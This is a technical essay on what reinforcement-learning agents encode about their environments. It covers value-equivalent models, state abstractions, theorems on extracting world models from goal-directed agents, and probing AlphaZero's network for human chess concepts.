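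Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, which starts out large and always contains the true model. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a model needs 10 next-state probabilities for each of 40 combinations of state and action. Each group of 10 sums to 1, which leaves 360 numbers to choose freely. Matching one value function adds one equation per combination, so up to 320 of those numbers remain undetermined. Grimm and colleagues prove that 10 linearly independent functions, with policies that together cover all four actions, determine all 360.

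Most functions on a set of states are not the value function of any policy, so an agent has no obvious need to get them all right. *Proper Value Equivalence*, a later paper by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), requires only that a model give the correct value function for each policy considered. Many different models can meet this requirement even when it covers every policy, and planning with any of them produces an optimal policy. A model may also assign arbitrary behaviour to features that don't affect the values considered, such as the background of an image. Suppose a lamp in the maze switches on and off at random. For policies that ignore the lamp, a model in which it always stays on gives the same value functions as the true one.

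A value-equivalent model can therefore treat states of equal value as the same, replace a certain result with a lottery, and be wrong about anything irrelevant to reward, all without lowering the return. But Grimm and colleagues point out that if the test omits even one deterministic policy, that policy may be the only optimal one, and a model that passes may get its value wrong. So getting values right for the agent's current policy alone does not guarantee good planning.

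Limited capacity gives a designer a reason to prefer an inaccurate model. In their 2020 experiments, Grimm's group collected data with a random policy in several small environments, including a four-room grid and a game of catching a falling object. They fitted some models to predict the next state as accurately as possible and others to match value updates, then planned with each. In the two environments where they matched updates to the value functions of random policies, the value-matching models led to better policies at every model size, and their advantage was largest when the models were most restricted. This fits the evolutionary simulations, in which limited detail also favoured encodings tuned to payoff.

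### A ladder of state abstractions

A model-free agent has no explicit model that could be wrong, but its encoder may still give several states the same code, a grouping called a *state abstraction*. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the many proposed groupings into one scheme. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment with states, actions and rewards. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) lists five types of abstraction, from the one that preserves the most information to the one that preserves the least.

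The strictest is *bisimulation*, which merges two states s and t only if

r(s, a) = r(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a)

for every action a and every group C of merged states. In words, each action earns the same reward in both states and has the same chance of leading to each group. The next type merges states whose action values agree under every policy. Then come groupings by optimal action values, by the best action together with its value, and finally by the best action alone.

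If the lamp in the maze is equally likely to be on or off at each step, the six ordinary squares make 12 states, one lit and one dark for each square. The table shows which states each type merges at its coarsest. The last column gives a new task that the robot could not perform optimally if its encoder stayed fixed.

| States merge if they agree on | Codes | What merges | A later task that fails |
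|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and dynamics | 6 | The lit and dark versions of each square | The reward depends on the lamp |
| Action values under every policy | 6 | The same | The same |
| Optimal action values | 5 | Also A1 with B1 | The exit moves to just above A1 |
| Best action and its value | 4 | Also A2 with B2 | The exit moves to where the pit is |
| Best action | 3 | A1, A2, B1 and B2 together | The robot may stop anywhere for a reward of 0.75 |

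Bisimulation discards only the lamp. It distinguishes A1 from B1 because moving right, right and down leads out of the maze from A1 but not from B1. Grouping by optimal action values merges these two squares, although they are six steps apart, more than any other pair. If the exit moved to just above A1, the robot would need to go up from A1 and right from B1, but it cannot choose different actions for the two squares if they have the same code.

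Keeping only the best action and its value also discards what the other actions do. Moving right is best in both A2 and B2 and worth 0.81 in each, so the two squares get the same code, even though moving down hits a wall from A2 and ends in the pit from B2. Keeping only the best action discards distance as well. A robot that could stop for a reward of 0.75 should stop in A1, where continuing is worth 0.729, but continue from A2, where continuing is worth 0.81. If A1 and A2 shared a code, the robot would have to do the same thing in both.

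Coarser groupings can also interfere with learning the original task. Walsh and colleagues report that planning over merged states yields an optimal policy for every type except the last. They also report that Q-learning, which applies the temporal-difference rule to action values, converges to optimal behaviour with the first three types. If states share only a best action and its value, the estimates may never settle. In the merged code for A2 and B2, for example, moving down is worth 0.729 from one square and 0 from the other, so its estimate shifts with how often the robot visits each. But any mixture of those two numbers is below 0.81, the value of going right, so the robot still learns to go right.

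Grouping by best action can make value learning fail completely. Suppose we add a starting room with one chute to A1 and another to A2. Both chutes lead to the same code, so value learning gives the robot no basis for preferring the one that lands it closer to the exit. A method that searches for a policy directly, without estimating values, could still find the right chute.

An agent that learns action values may also have to encode facts about actions that it should never take. In another grid world, Walsh and colleagues included a colour setting and an action that changed it. This action never helped, and its penalty was larger for some colours than for others. An encoding had to include the colour to preserve all optimal action values, but the position was enough to preserve just the best action and its value.

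These groupings require exact equality, which is rare in practice. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) shows that merging states that are only similar, for example in their optimal action values or dynamics, can preserve nearly optimal behaviour. In the maze, the optimal action values of A1 and A2 differ by at most 0.081, so a tolerance of 0.1 would allow them to be merged. This weakens the argument that a reward function without ties will force an agent to distinguish every state, because an agent loses little by ignoring tiny differences in value.

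An encoding may not even need to predict its own next code. An encoding is *Markov* if the current code and action contain everything relevant to the next code and reward. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that near-optimal behaviour is sometimes possible without this property, and that dropping the requirement allows many more states to be merged.

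### Why networks keep more or less than the task requires

The ladder describes what an encoder may discard. What it actually discards depends partly on other features of training, including the agent's own behaviour, because an agent that has settled on a route stops observing most of its environment.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, tested this in a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals gives a reward of +1 and which gives −1. The signal appears only once, so the agent must remember it. But once the agent has learned to take one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, it can tell from its position alone which goal to choose, and the signal is redundant as long as it stays on its usual paths. For the test, the researchers added ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other.

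Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains only on recent experience from the agent's current policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns action values from a buffer of stored experience, which can include actions from much earlier policies. The PPO agents improved in the icy maze at first, then got worse as they settled on their preferred paths. DQN agents with a buffer of 100,000 experiences continued to perform optimally, while those with a buffer of 10,000 also got worse.

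One reason to expect networks to keep more distinctions than the final policy needs is that early training requires them. In this experiment, the PPO agents used the signal early on but later stopped. A distinction that mattered early can therefore disappear from an agent's behaviour unless the training data still includes experience that requires it. The signal may still have been present in the network's activations without affecting the agent's choices.

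The same experiments provide evidence that limited exploration makes agents use less information than the whole environment requires. When Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones, performance in the icy maze no longer declined. Random actions did not always solve the problem in a second maze, where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door. In a third maze, PPO agents could see their full position but stopped using the part of the input that gave their row. All three mazes were small grid worlds, and the researchers made no claim about how common the effect is in realistic settings. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up on the same problem, lists several other studies that report it.

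Training also puts little pressure on a network to distinguish states that the agent rarely visits. If a state comes up in one run in 10,000 and the wrong action there reduces the reward by 0.5, always taking that action lowers the average reward by only 0.00005 per run. Whether a particular network merges such a state with others depends on how well it generalises from more common states.

Trained networks tend to favour simple functions over complicated ones that fit equally well, and this *simplicity bias* could also remove distinctions from their representations. A network might learn to go right until it reaches a corner and then turn toward the exit, without encoding distance. This explanation for what reward-trained agents leave out is a conjecture.

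The design and training of networks also favour keeping extra information. A loss based only on reward does not penalise unused information, as the comparison with evolutionary models showed. Many networks also have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, so information passes through the block unless the block learns to cancel it. These are good reasons to expect extra information to survive, but they do not establish how much survives in a trained agent.

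More direct measurements come from agents that have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts returns. The two often share an encoder, in which case training may favour features that suit one at the expense of the other, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave each its own encoder and estimated how much information the encoders contained about various quantities.

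They illustrate the difference with a robot that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor needs only two codes, one for "accept" and one for "reject", which is the lowest level of the ladder. The critic needs to predict total future reward, which depends on how many parts remain. An encoding of this prediction alone would not show whether the current part was defective, so the actor could not use it.

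PPO agents trained on Procgen, a set of 16 games with many generated levels, specialised in the expected directions. The table gives the change in information compared with a shared encoder.

| Information about | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
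| Whether two codes come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

A Markov encoding would preserve as much of the last two quantities as possible. Each part gained one and lost the other, and Garcin and colleagues found no significant correlation between performance and the sum of the two. These agents therefore became good at their games without moving toward encodings that describe how the environment changes.

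The actor's encoder also contained more information about the return than a shared encoder did, even though it was no longer trained to predict returns. Garcin and colleagues attributed this to the critic's influence on the policy, which led the agent to observations containing more information about value. The actor's encoder retained about the same fraction of that information as the shared encoder had. These measurements are evidence that an encoder can carry information its own training objective does not require, although some information about value may be inseparable from information about the best action.

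Extra information does not always make an encoding more faithful. An assembly-line agent that recognises its training levels could learn that the triangular part is defective whenever there are three parts on the line. That rule might work on every training level and fail on new ones. The agent would then encode more detail than the task requires, and the extra detail would be a shortcut.

### One optimum among many

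To take the shortest route in the invented maze, the robot must have different codes for states with different best actions, which is the separation condition applied to a single task. Of the about 4.2 million ways to group the 12 states, 16,560 satisfy this condition, with between 3 and 12 codes. If the robot must also be able to assign the correct optimal value to every action, 240 groupings remain, with between 5 and 12 codes.

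An interface that groups states only by payoff is the coarsest member of such a set. The set also contains the full description of the maze and every encoding that subdivides the interface's groups. Most of the 16,560 groupings are neither faithful nor purely payoff-based. One, for example, merges A1 with B2 when the lamp is on but separates them when it is off.

As with the pool robot, all of these encodings allow the same return, so the interface prediction depends on what, besides reward, determines which one an agent learns. In Suau's T-maze, the reward was the same throughout, but the size of the DQN's replay buffer affected whether agents could still choose the right goal after leaving their usual path. An interface in a trained agent is therefore evidence about its experience and capacity as well as its reward.

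## Theorems about agents that pursue many goals

The false map of the maze works because only one exit gives a reward. If the robot also had to reach A1 on some runs, A1 and B1 would have different values for that goal, and a map that confused them would lead to wrong values. Each new goal can therefore rule out some false models. Recent theorems establish how many goals are needed to rule out all of them, given either an agent's choices or the values it assigns to actions.

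The idea that a competent agent must model its world goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that the theorem shows only that an agent which minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy, although people often cite it as proof that anything able to control a system is a model of it. Under the theorem, even a policy that takes the same action in every state would count as a model. Richens and colleagues set out to prove that a sufficiently general agent's policy contains the information needed to simulate its environment.

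### How a choice reveals a probability

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal as input, and its policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same goal and history. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or architecture.

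The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal strings such sub-goals into a sequence, or offers a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the best possible P(success)).

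The shortfall from the best possible performance is the agent's *regret*.

Suppose a robot works in a building with three rooms, A, B and C, and can walk from any room to any other in one step. Room A also has a lift, which takes the robot to B with probability 0.5 and to C with probability 0.3, and otherwise leaves it in A. We want to find the lift's probability of reaching C, 0.3, from the robot's choices alone.

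We start the robot in B, where the lift button does nothing, and give it a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press the button first, then ride the lift from A ten times and land in C at most k times. Or it can walk first, then ride the lift from A ten times and land in C more than k times. The first action only commits the robot to one of these options. Since the robot can always return to A, its chance of success with either option depends only on the lift.

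| k | Chance of at most k landings in C | Chance of more than k | Best first action | Actions open to a robot with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | walk | walk |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | walk | either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | press | either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | press | press |

An optimal robot switches to pressing the button when k reaches 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose either option when k is 2 or 3, because the worse option has more than half the better one's chance of success. It must choose correctly when k is 1 or 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

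Repeating this for every state, action and outcome yields a full model of the environment. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Ten rides correspond to a depth of 21, since each ride takes two sub-goals and the first action adds one more. With δ at 0.5, the bound for the lift is 0.20, and it falls to 0.02 with 1,000 rides. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.99, the bound is also 0.02 with 50,000 rides. So even an agent that performs poorly must have accurate information about the dynamics if its performance extends to very long goals. For nearly perfect agents, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

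The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the lift went to the roof once in 1,000 rides, the guarantee would allow an error of 0.0011 with 1,000 rides and a failure rate of 0.2, which is larger than the probability of 0.001. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent may not have to learn such transitions at all.

An agent whose goals all concern the next step does not need a world model. It only has to know which action is most likely to reach each set of states. If the robot is in A and has to be in C one step later, it should walk, whatever the lift does. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices place no limit on any transition probability, because the choices are all consistent with a world in which every action has the same effects. Most of the evolutionary simulations of perception rewarded each choice immediately, so their agents did not need to learn dynamics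 either.

### Agents that fail some goals

Real agents rarely meet a standard that covers every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested agents that did not meet it. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most 5 states. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The researchers then used a simpler procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. It compares two unbroken runs, such as landing in C on each of several rides with missing it on each of several others.

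Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The estimates were still fairly accurate. At a depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Increasing the depth to 600 lowered the error for the agents trained on 10,000 steps only to 0.031.

However, these agents were model-based. Each had learned an explicit model and planned with it, although the extraction procedure had no access to that model. The experiment therefore tested whether the procedure works, not whether model-free agents acquire models. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own models, because in 10,000 steps an agent tries each state-action pair about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 samples typically gives an error of about 0.03.

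A model-free agent would also find these goals very hard to learn from reward. For the lift, at a depth of 50, one choice would be between missing C on 50 rides in a row and landing there on 15 in a row. Either would succeed less than once in 50 million attempts. An agent with a model can calculate which is more likely, but an agent that learns from its successes would almost never have one to learn from. The procedure in the proof avoids this problem because one of its two options always has at least an even chance of success.

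### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the theorem's assumptions. The first was that the policy is deterministic. If the robot chooses its first action at random, we can find the value of k at which pressing the button becomes more likely than walking.

This requires a failure rate below 0.5. A robot that tossed a fair coin each time would have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing about the lift from its choices. The guaranteed accuracy is also lower. With 1,000 rides, the largest possible error for the lift rises from 0.016 to 0.022 if δ is 0.2, and from 0.020 to 0.034 if δ is 0.45. For a fixed failure rate, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the proof no longer gives the faster improvement for nearly perfect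 agents.

Dropping the second assumption, full observation, does not reduce accuracy any further. If the robot has no sensors and moves at random, it will still keep reaching the lift, and its chances in the two options are the same as before. To choose the better option, it must still know how often the lift goes to C.

Cifuentes calls this result "somewhat counterintuitive" and explains how much it depends on the set-up. The goals refer to the actual rooms, so the robot can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, a robot that always observed the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the building. Moving at random is also optimal only because delay isn't penalised, and the result might be false if it were. The result concerns how the world changes, so a robot without sensors could know the lift's probabilities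 exactly but not know which room it was in.

Cifuentes also proved an error bound for simpler goals, similar to those in the 2025 experiment. A single landing in C has a probability of 0.3, which is lower than the chance of missing C three times in a row (0.34) but higher than the chance of missing it four times (0.24). We can infer from an optimal robot's choices in these two cases that the probability is between 0.276 and 0.318. Each goal combines only two sequences, whereas exactly three landings in ten rides can happen in 120 orders. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below 0.5, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than under the original theorem's general bound.

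### Solving the Bellman equation for the dynamics

An agent that learns action values has a value even for actions it would never take. As Letcher and colleagues show, this makes it possible to work out the dynamics from much simpler goals. They start from the Bellman equation, the consistency condition that underlies temporal-difference learning. For a goal g, it is

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × M(s′, g), where M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g).

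The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and M(s′, g) is the value of arriving in s′ when the goal is g. Reinforcement learning normally uses experience of the dynamics P to find the values Q. If we already know Q, the rewards and the discount factor, only the transition probabilities are unknown. Each goal then gives one linear equation for every state and action, with one unknown for each possible next state.

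Suppose the robot in the building has to reach a target room, where it receives a reward of 1 and the run ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, arriving in the target room is worth 1, and arriving in either of the other rooms is worth 0.9, because the robot can walk to the target in one more step.

| Goal | Worth of landing in A | Worth of landing in B | Worth of landing in C | Value of taking the lift |
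|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Reach B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Reach C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 |

Each row of the table is an equation. If we write p with a subscript for the probability of landing in each room, the second row is

0.9p_A + p_B + 0.9p_C = 0.95.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so the left side equals 0.9 + 0.1p_B, and p_B must be 0.5. The third row gives 0.3 for C, which leaves 0.2 for A. When the goal is B or C, the robot should walk there and ignore the lift, but its action values are still enough to work out where the lift goes.

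If the robot's only goal were B, we could find p_B but not how the remaining 0.5 divides between A and C. In general, the solution is unique if the matrix M has full rank, meaning it has as many linearly independent rows as there are states. Without other information, we therefore need at least as many goals as states. Two goals were enough here because we also knew that the probabilities add up to 1. If an action can lead to at most N states, N − 1 goals with generic rewards are sufficient when we know which states those are, and 2N − 1 when we don't.

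Letcher and colleagues prove that, in finite stochastic environments, the matrix has full rank for almost every policy if the goals *span* the states. The simplest such set has one goal for each state, with a reward for reaching that state. In finite deterministic environments, each action leads to one state, so we only have to find the state whose worth equals the action's value. A single reward function is enough unless it leaves ties like those in the maze. Adding a small random amount to the reward in each state almost surely removes these ties.

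Small errors in the values can greatly change the solution. If the robot valued the lift at 0.94 instead of 0.95 when its goal was B, we would calculate p_B as 0.4 instead of 0.5. The effect is large here because the rooms differ so little in value.

To extract a model from a trained agent, Letcher and colleagues developed *P-learning*. It starts with a guess about the dynamics and adjusts it repeatedly so that the two sides of the Bellman equation come closer together. For a small environment, the adjustment for each state and action is

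P ← P − αMᵀ(MP − Q),

where α sets the size of the step. If the values are exact and M has full rank, P converges to the true dynamics. Otherwise, whatever the values leave undetermined depends on the initial guess. With B as the only goal and equal starting probabilities, a version restricted to valid probabilities would give 0.5 for B and 0.25 each for A and C.

### Models extracted from trained agents

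Letcher and colleagues tried this on agents trained with a deep version of Q-learning. In FourRooms, a grid world with 68 cells, they extracted a model from each agent and planned with it for two goals the agent had never trained on.

| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Return from planning with the extracted model |
|---|---|---|
| No chance | 1 | optimal |
| Windy: half of all moves veer 90 degrees | 4 | within about 1% of optimal |
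| Teleporting: four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of optimal |

The theorem for worlds with chance would require 68 goals in the teleporting version, so 20 goals was much better than expected. The extraction method had some help in the other two versions. In the version without chance, the rewards included random noise to break ties, and the method assumed that every action has a single outcome. In the windy version, the method assumed that the agent either stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell.

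Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints, whose angles and velocities vary continuously. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on only four goals, each a position for the arm's fingertip, whereas the theorems would require infinitely many goals of this kind. The agents' action values were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, while the error of the extracted model was 0.00012. Planning with the model gave nearly optimal results for a more distant position, for a particular pair of joint angles and even for a target velocity, although no training reward had depended on velocity. Velocity still affects how soon the fingertip reaches a position, so an agent has to take it into account to predict its return. A variable that never affects reward, like the lamp in the maze, would not affect the action values.

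The researchers also trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes, with ten runs each. Agents with higher returns contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. This doesn't show that the agents performed better because they had better models, because a network with more accurate action values will both act better and give more accurate equations to solve.

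There are other reasons for caution about these results. The extraction network for Reacher started out predicting almost no change from the current state, which is a good guess for an arm that moves little in one step. Its low error is therefore less convincing than the planning results. Training also used hindsight experience replay, which reuses past experience as if the agent had been pursuing other goals, so the agents may have learned from more than four goals.

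In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent with four positions as goals and another with four velocities. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They concluded that agents with very different objectives can encode nearly the same model. However, the errors the models shared could also have come from the extraction network, which had the same design and training in both cases.

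### Changed environments and causal knowledge

These results concern new goals in an unchanged environment. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a similar theorem about changed environments. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its world, one that represents which variables affect which others.

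An agent must learn more to adapt to changes in its environment than to pursue new goals. In the region where the pool robot trained, the green pools were exactly the good ones. A robot that has learned how often each kind of pool comes up can plan for any goal there without learning whether salinity determines colour or colour determines salinity, because either would produce the same combinations with the same frequencies. But if someone dyed all the pools green, only a robot that had learned the direction of the effect could infer that their salinity had not changed. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem about goals and still rely on a shortcut that fails when the environment changes.

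### Extractable information and internal models

Even in an unchanged environment, information that a researcher can extract from an agent may not be a model that the agent can use. Suppose the robot had a table listing the best first action for each value of k. We could work out from the table that the lift goes to C about 30% of the time, but the robot could not apply that fact to other goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

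In the Reacher experiment, the agent's values contained enough information to reach a target velocity, but the agent had no means of pursuing one, so Letcher and colleagues had to extract the model and run a separate planning algorithm on it. They describe this as a hidden capability to generalise, but because it depends on an outside planner, the capability belongs to the agent and the planner together.

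Richens and colleagues reply that a policy is a function of the network's activations, so a sufficiently general agent's activations must also encode the model. They add that their procedure needs no training on labelled examples, whereas with a probe it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent or the probe. But this doesn't show that the model is encoded in an accessible form. Li and colleagues require that a simple function can recover the model from one layer's activations, while the extraction procedure combines an agent's responses to a great many hypothetical goals.

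Letcher and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Zhu, Huang and Russell, who found families of environments whose dynamics have exponentially smaller representations than their optimal action values. In such environments, a network with limited capacity could save a lot of space by storing the dynamics and calculating values when needed. It is plausible that agents with many goals do this, but none of the theorems proves that training finds such a solution.

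A second objection is that the researcher supplies much of the model. Both methods start from a list of the environment's states and actions, and P-learning also needs the reward functions. If we described the pools only by colour, we could at best recover how colours follow one another. The methods therefore cannot show that an agent's own categories match those of the world. The goals in the 2025 proof also refer to every state by name, so they already require the agent to distinguish all the states. The theorem extends this requirement to transitions.

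A related worry is that the theorem recovers the true dynamics rather than the agent's beliefs about them. Richens and colleagues answer that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, which may be wrong, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound. This version assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot be evidence that one exists.

The regret assumption is also very demanding. Letcher and colleagues calculate that the original proof requires competence on D × A × S² goals, where D is the depth, A the number of actions and S the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 100, that is 200,000 goals. The goals are also close to direct questions about the dynamics, since choosing between "at most three landings in ten" and "more than three" amounts to judging the lift's probability. An agent that answers all such questions well unsurprisingly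 has information about the dynamics.

Richens and colleagues respond that the proof uses only a small subset of the possible goals, that other sets of simple tasks would probably work, and that their experiment succeeded with agents that violated the assumption. The experiment provides only limited support because those agents already had explicit models. Letcher and colleagues' results are better evidence about model-free agents, although they come from small environments and agents that learn action values.

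These theorems guarantee little about an agent that has a single goal and for which many states have the same value. Chess is an extreme example, because every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so a great many positions have the same value under perfect play.

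## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

A payoff-based encoding could support perfect chess while keeping very little information about the board. For each position, it would need only the result under best play (a win, draw or loss) and one move that secures that result. AlphaZero's output distinguishes 4,672 moves, so about 14,000 codes would cover every position, and none would have to record where the pieces stand. The same kind of grouping merged A2 with B2 in the maze. A real network would still have to compute much more to arrive at such codes.

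Researchers at DeepMind and Google tested whether the activations of AlphaZero's network encode concepts that human players talk about, such as checks, passed pawns and king safety.

### The signal that trains AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is v, an estimate of the game's outcome between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The other is p, a probability for each move. A tree search then uses both. For every move in a training game it simulates 800 lines of play, favouring moves with a high probability, a high value and few visits so far. The share of visits that each move collects gives a second set of probabilities, π, from which AlphaZero chooses its move. When the game ends, it has a result z of +1, 0 or −1. Silver and colleagues adjust the network's weights θ to reduce

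l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the moves a. The first term pulls the value estimate toward the result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search. The last term penalises large weights, which puts mild pressure on the network to keep its computations simple.

Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 0.6 and a quiet king move 0.3. The search finds that the capture lets the opponent checkmate on the next move, and it ends with 40 of its 800 visits on the capture and 720 on the king move, so the targets are 0.05 and 0.9. The network produces p before the search begins, so to match these targets in similar positions it has to detect the danger from the board alone. Training on π therefore favours a network that predicts what a search would find.

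This signal carries much more information than the result of the game. The result has three possible values, so it carries at most 1.6 bits for the whole game, whereas π compares the available moves in each position, including moves that AlphaZero never played. The extra information comes from the rules of chess, which the search uses to generate positions, recognise the end of a game and score it. Silver and colleagues also used the rules to describe castling rights and repetitions in the input and to remove illegal moves from the output.

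AlphaZero's training is less purely reward-based than that of agents that learn values by temporal differences, because its search follows the exact rules of chess. The search's preferences still derive from reward, since they come from final results and from the network's own estimates of those results. But a model-free agent doesn't search with the rules, so evidence that AlphaZero's network encodes facts about chess doesn't show that such an agent would learn them too.

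The value target also differs from the game's true value. Since z comes from games between imperfect players, v estimates how such games tend to end. Many positions with the same result under perfect play therefore have different values. For example, two drawn positions can have quite different values if one is much harder to defend.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero for a million steps and examined its network at many points during training. In 80% of the self-play games, a player resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less. The other 20% were played to the end. The result of a game that ended in resignation depended partly on the network's own evaluation that the position was lost.

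### Reading a concept from the activations

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. One simple concept equals 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a strong chess program whose designers wrote its evaluation by hand, and programmed another 116 themselves. Some concepts are facts, such as whether a player is in check, and others are judgements, such as a score for king safety.

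The body of the network has 20 blocks, which the study counts as layers. Each produces 256 activations for every square of the board, or 16,384 in total. For a concept with many possible values, the probe is a weighted sum of these activations:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b.

McGrath and colleagues chose the probe's weights to minimise the squared error on 100,000 positions from human games, plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. This kind of penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, so the probe relies on a small part of the layer. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit chance patterns in the training positions. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe turned the weighted sum into a probability, and the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

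They scored each probe on 30,000 positions that it had not trained on. For a concept c with mean c̄, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)².

If three positions have concept values of −2, 0 and 2 and the probe predicts −1, 0 and 1, the squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. At 0.75, the typical error is half the concept's standard deviation, so a probe with a high score can still make sizeable errors on individual positions. The researchers rescaled accuracy on yes-or-no concepts in a similar way, so that guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

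The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer and at many stages of training. They used the same positions throughout, so a change in a probe's score during training must come from a change in the network. The positions came from human games, so the findings are limited to the kinds of positions people reach. This limit matters because strong Go programs have failed in positions far from ordinary play.

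### What a rising score means

A network can't add information about a position. The same input always produces the same activations, so a layer cannot contain anything about the board that was missing from the layer before it. In information theory this is the data processing inequality. If X is the concept and Z₁ and Z₂ are the activations of an earlier and a later layer, then

I(X; Z₁) ≥ I(X; Z₂),

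where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A layer can lose information, and if it gives two positions identical activations, no later layer can separate them again.

Later layers can make information easier to extract with a simple method such as a weighted sum. For example, a white bishop on b5 checks a black king on e8 only if c6 and d7 are both empty. A weighted sum of the input adds a fixed amount for each piece on each square, so the bishop's contribution cannot depend on whether those two squares are empty. After a few layers have combined information from neighbouring squares, a single activation may respond to the whole pattern, and a weighted sum of activations can then detect the check. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the point with an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand.

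*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, expresses this idea as *predictive V-information*, the information available to an observer who can use only a certain class of functions. For an observer limited to weighted sums, it is proportional to the r² of the best weighted sum. The score therefore measures how much of the information a weighted sum can recover from the network, and a low score doesn't show that the information is gone.

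A probe can score high for reasons other than training, so McGrath and colleagues ran the same probes on two baselines. The first was the raw input, which is in effect Li and colleagues' test for whether a model is learned. The second was the network at step 0, when its weights were random. An untrained network turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations, and some of these random combinations could make a concept readable by chance. Many concepts scored low on both baselines and much higher after training.

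A further control replaced the concept with a random number for each position, and the probes scored zero everywhere. No probe, however powerful, could predict an independent random number for a new position, so the control can't show whether a probe has learned a concept by itself instead of finding it in the network. It can expose a mistake such as overlap between training and test positions, though.

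Researchers who probe language models often use a stricter *control task*, in which the random labels follow a rule that a probe could memorise. In chess, each pair of squares that the two kings can occupy could be assigned a random number. A powerful probe could learn these numbers and predict them correctly in new positions with the same king placement. If it did nearly as well on this task as on king safety, its success on king safety would reveal little about the network. McGrath and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using sparse weighted sums as probes, because such simple probes can memorise little. A control task would have measured how much they could memorise.

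### Concepts that become readable with training

Stockfish's total score for a position estimates which side is better. Early in training, the probes could hardly predict this score from AlphaZero's activations. Their accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onward, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Many other concepts became readable from around 32,000 steps. For a typical concept, probe accuracy rose quickly over the first ten layers and then stayed flat.

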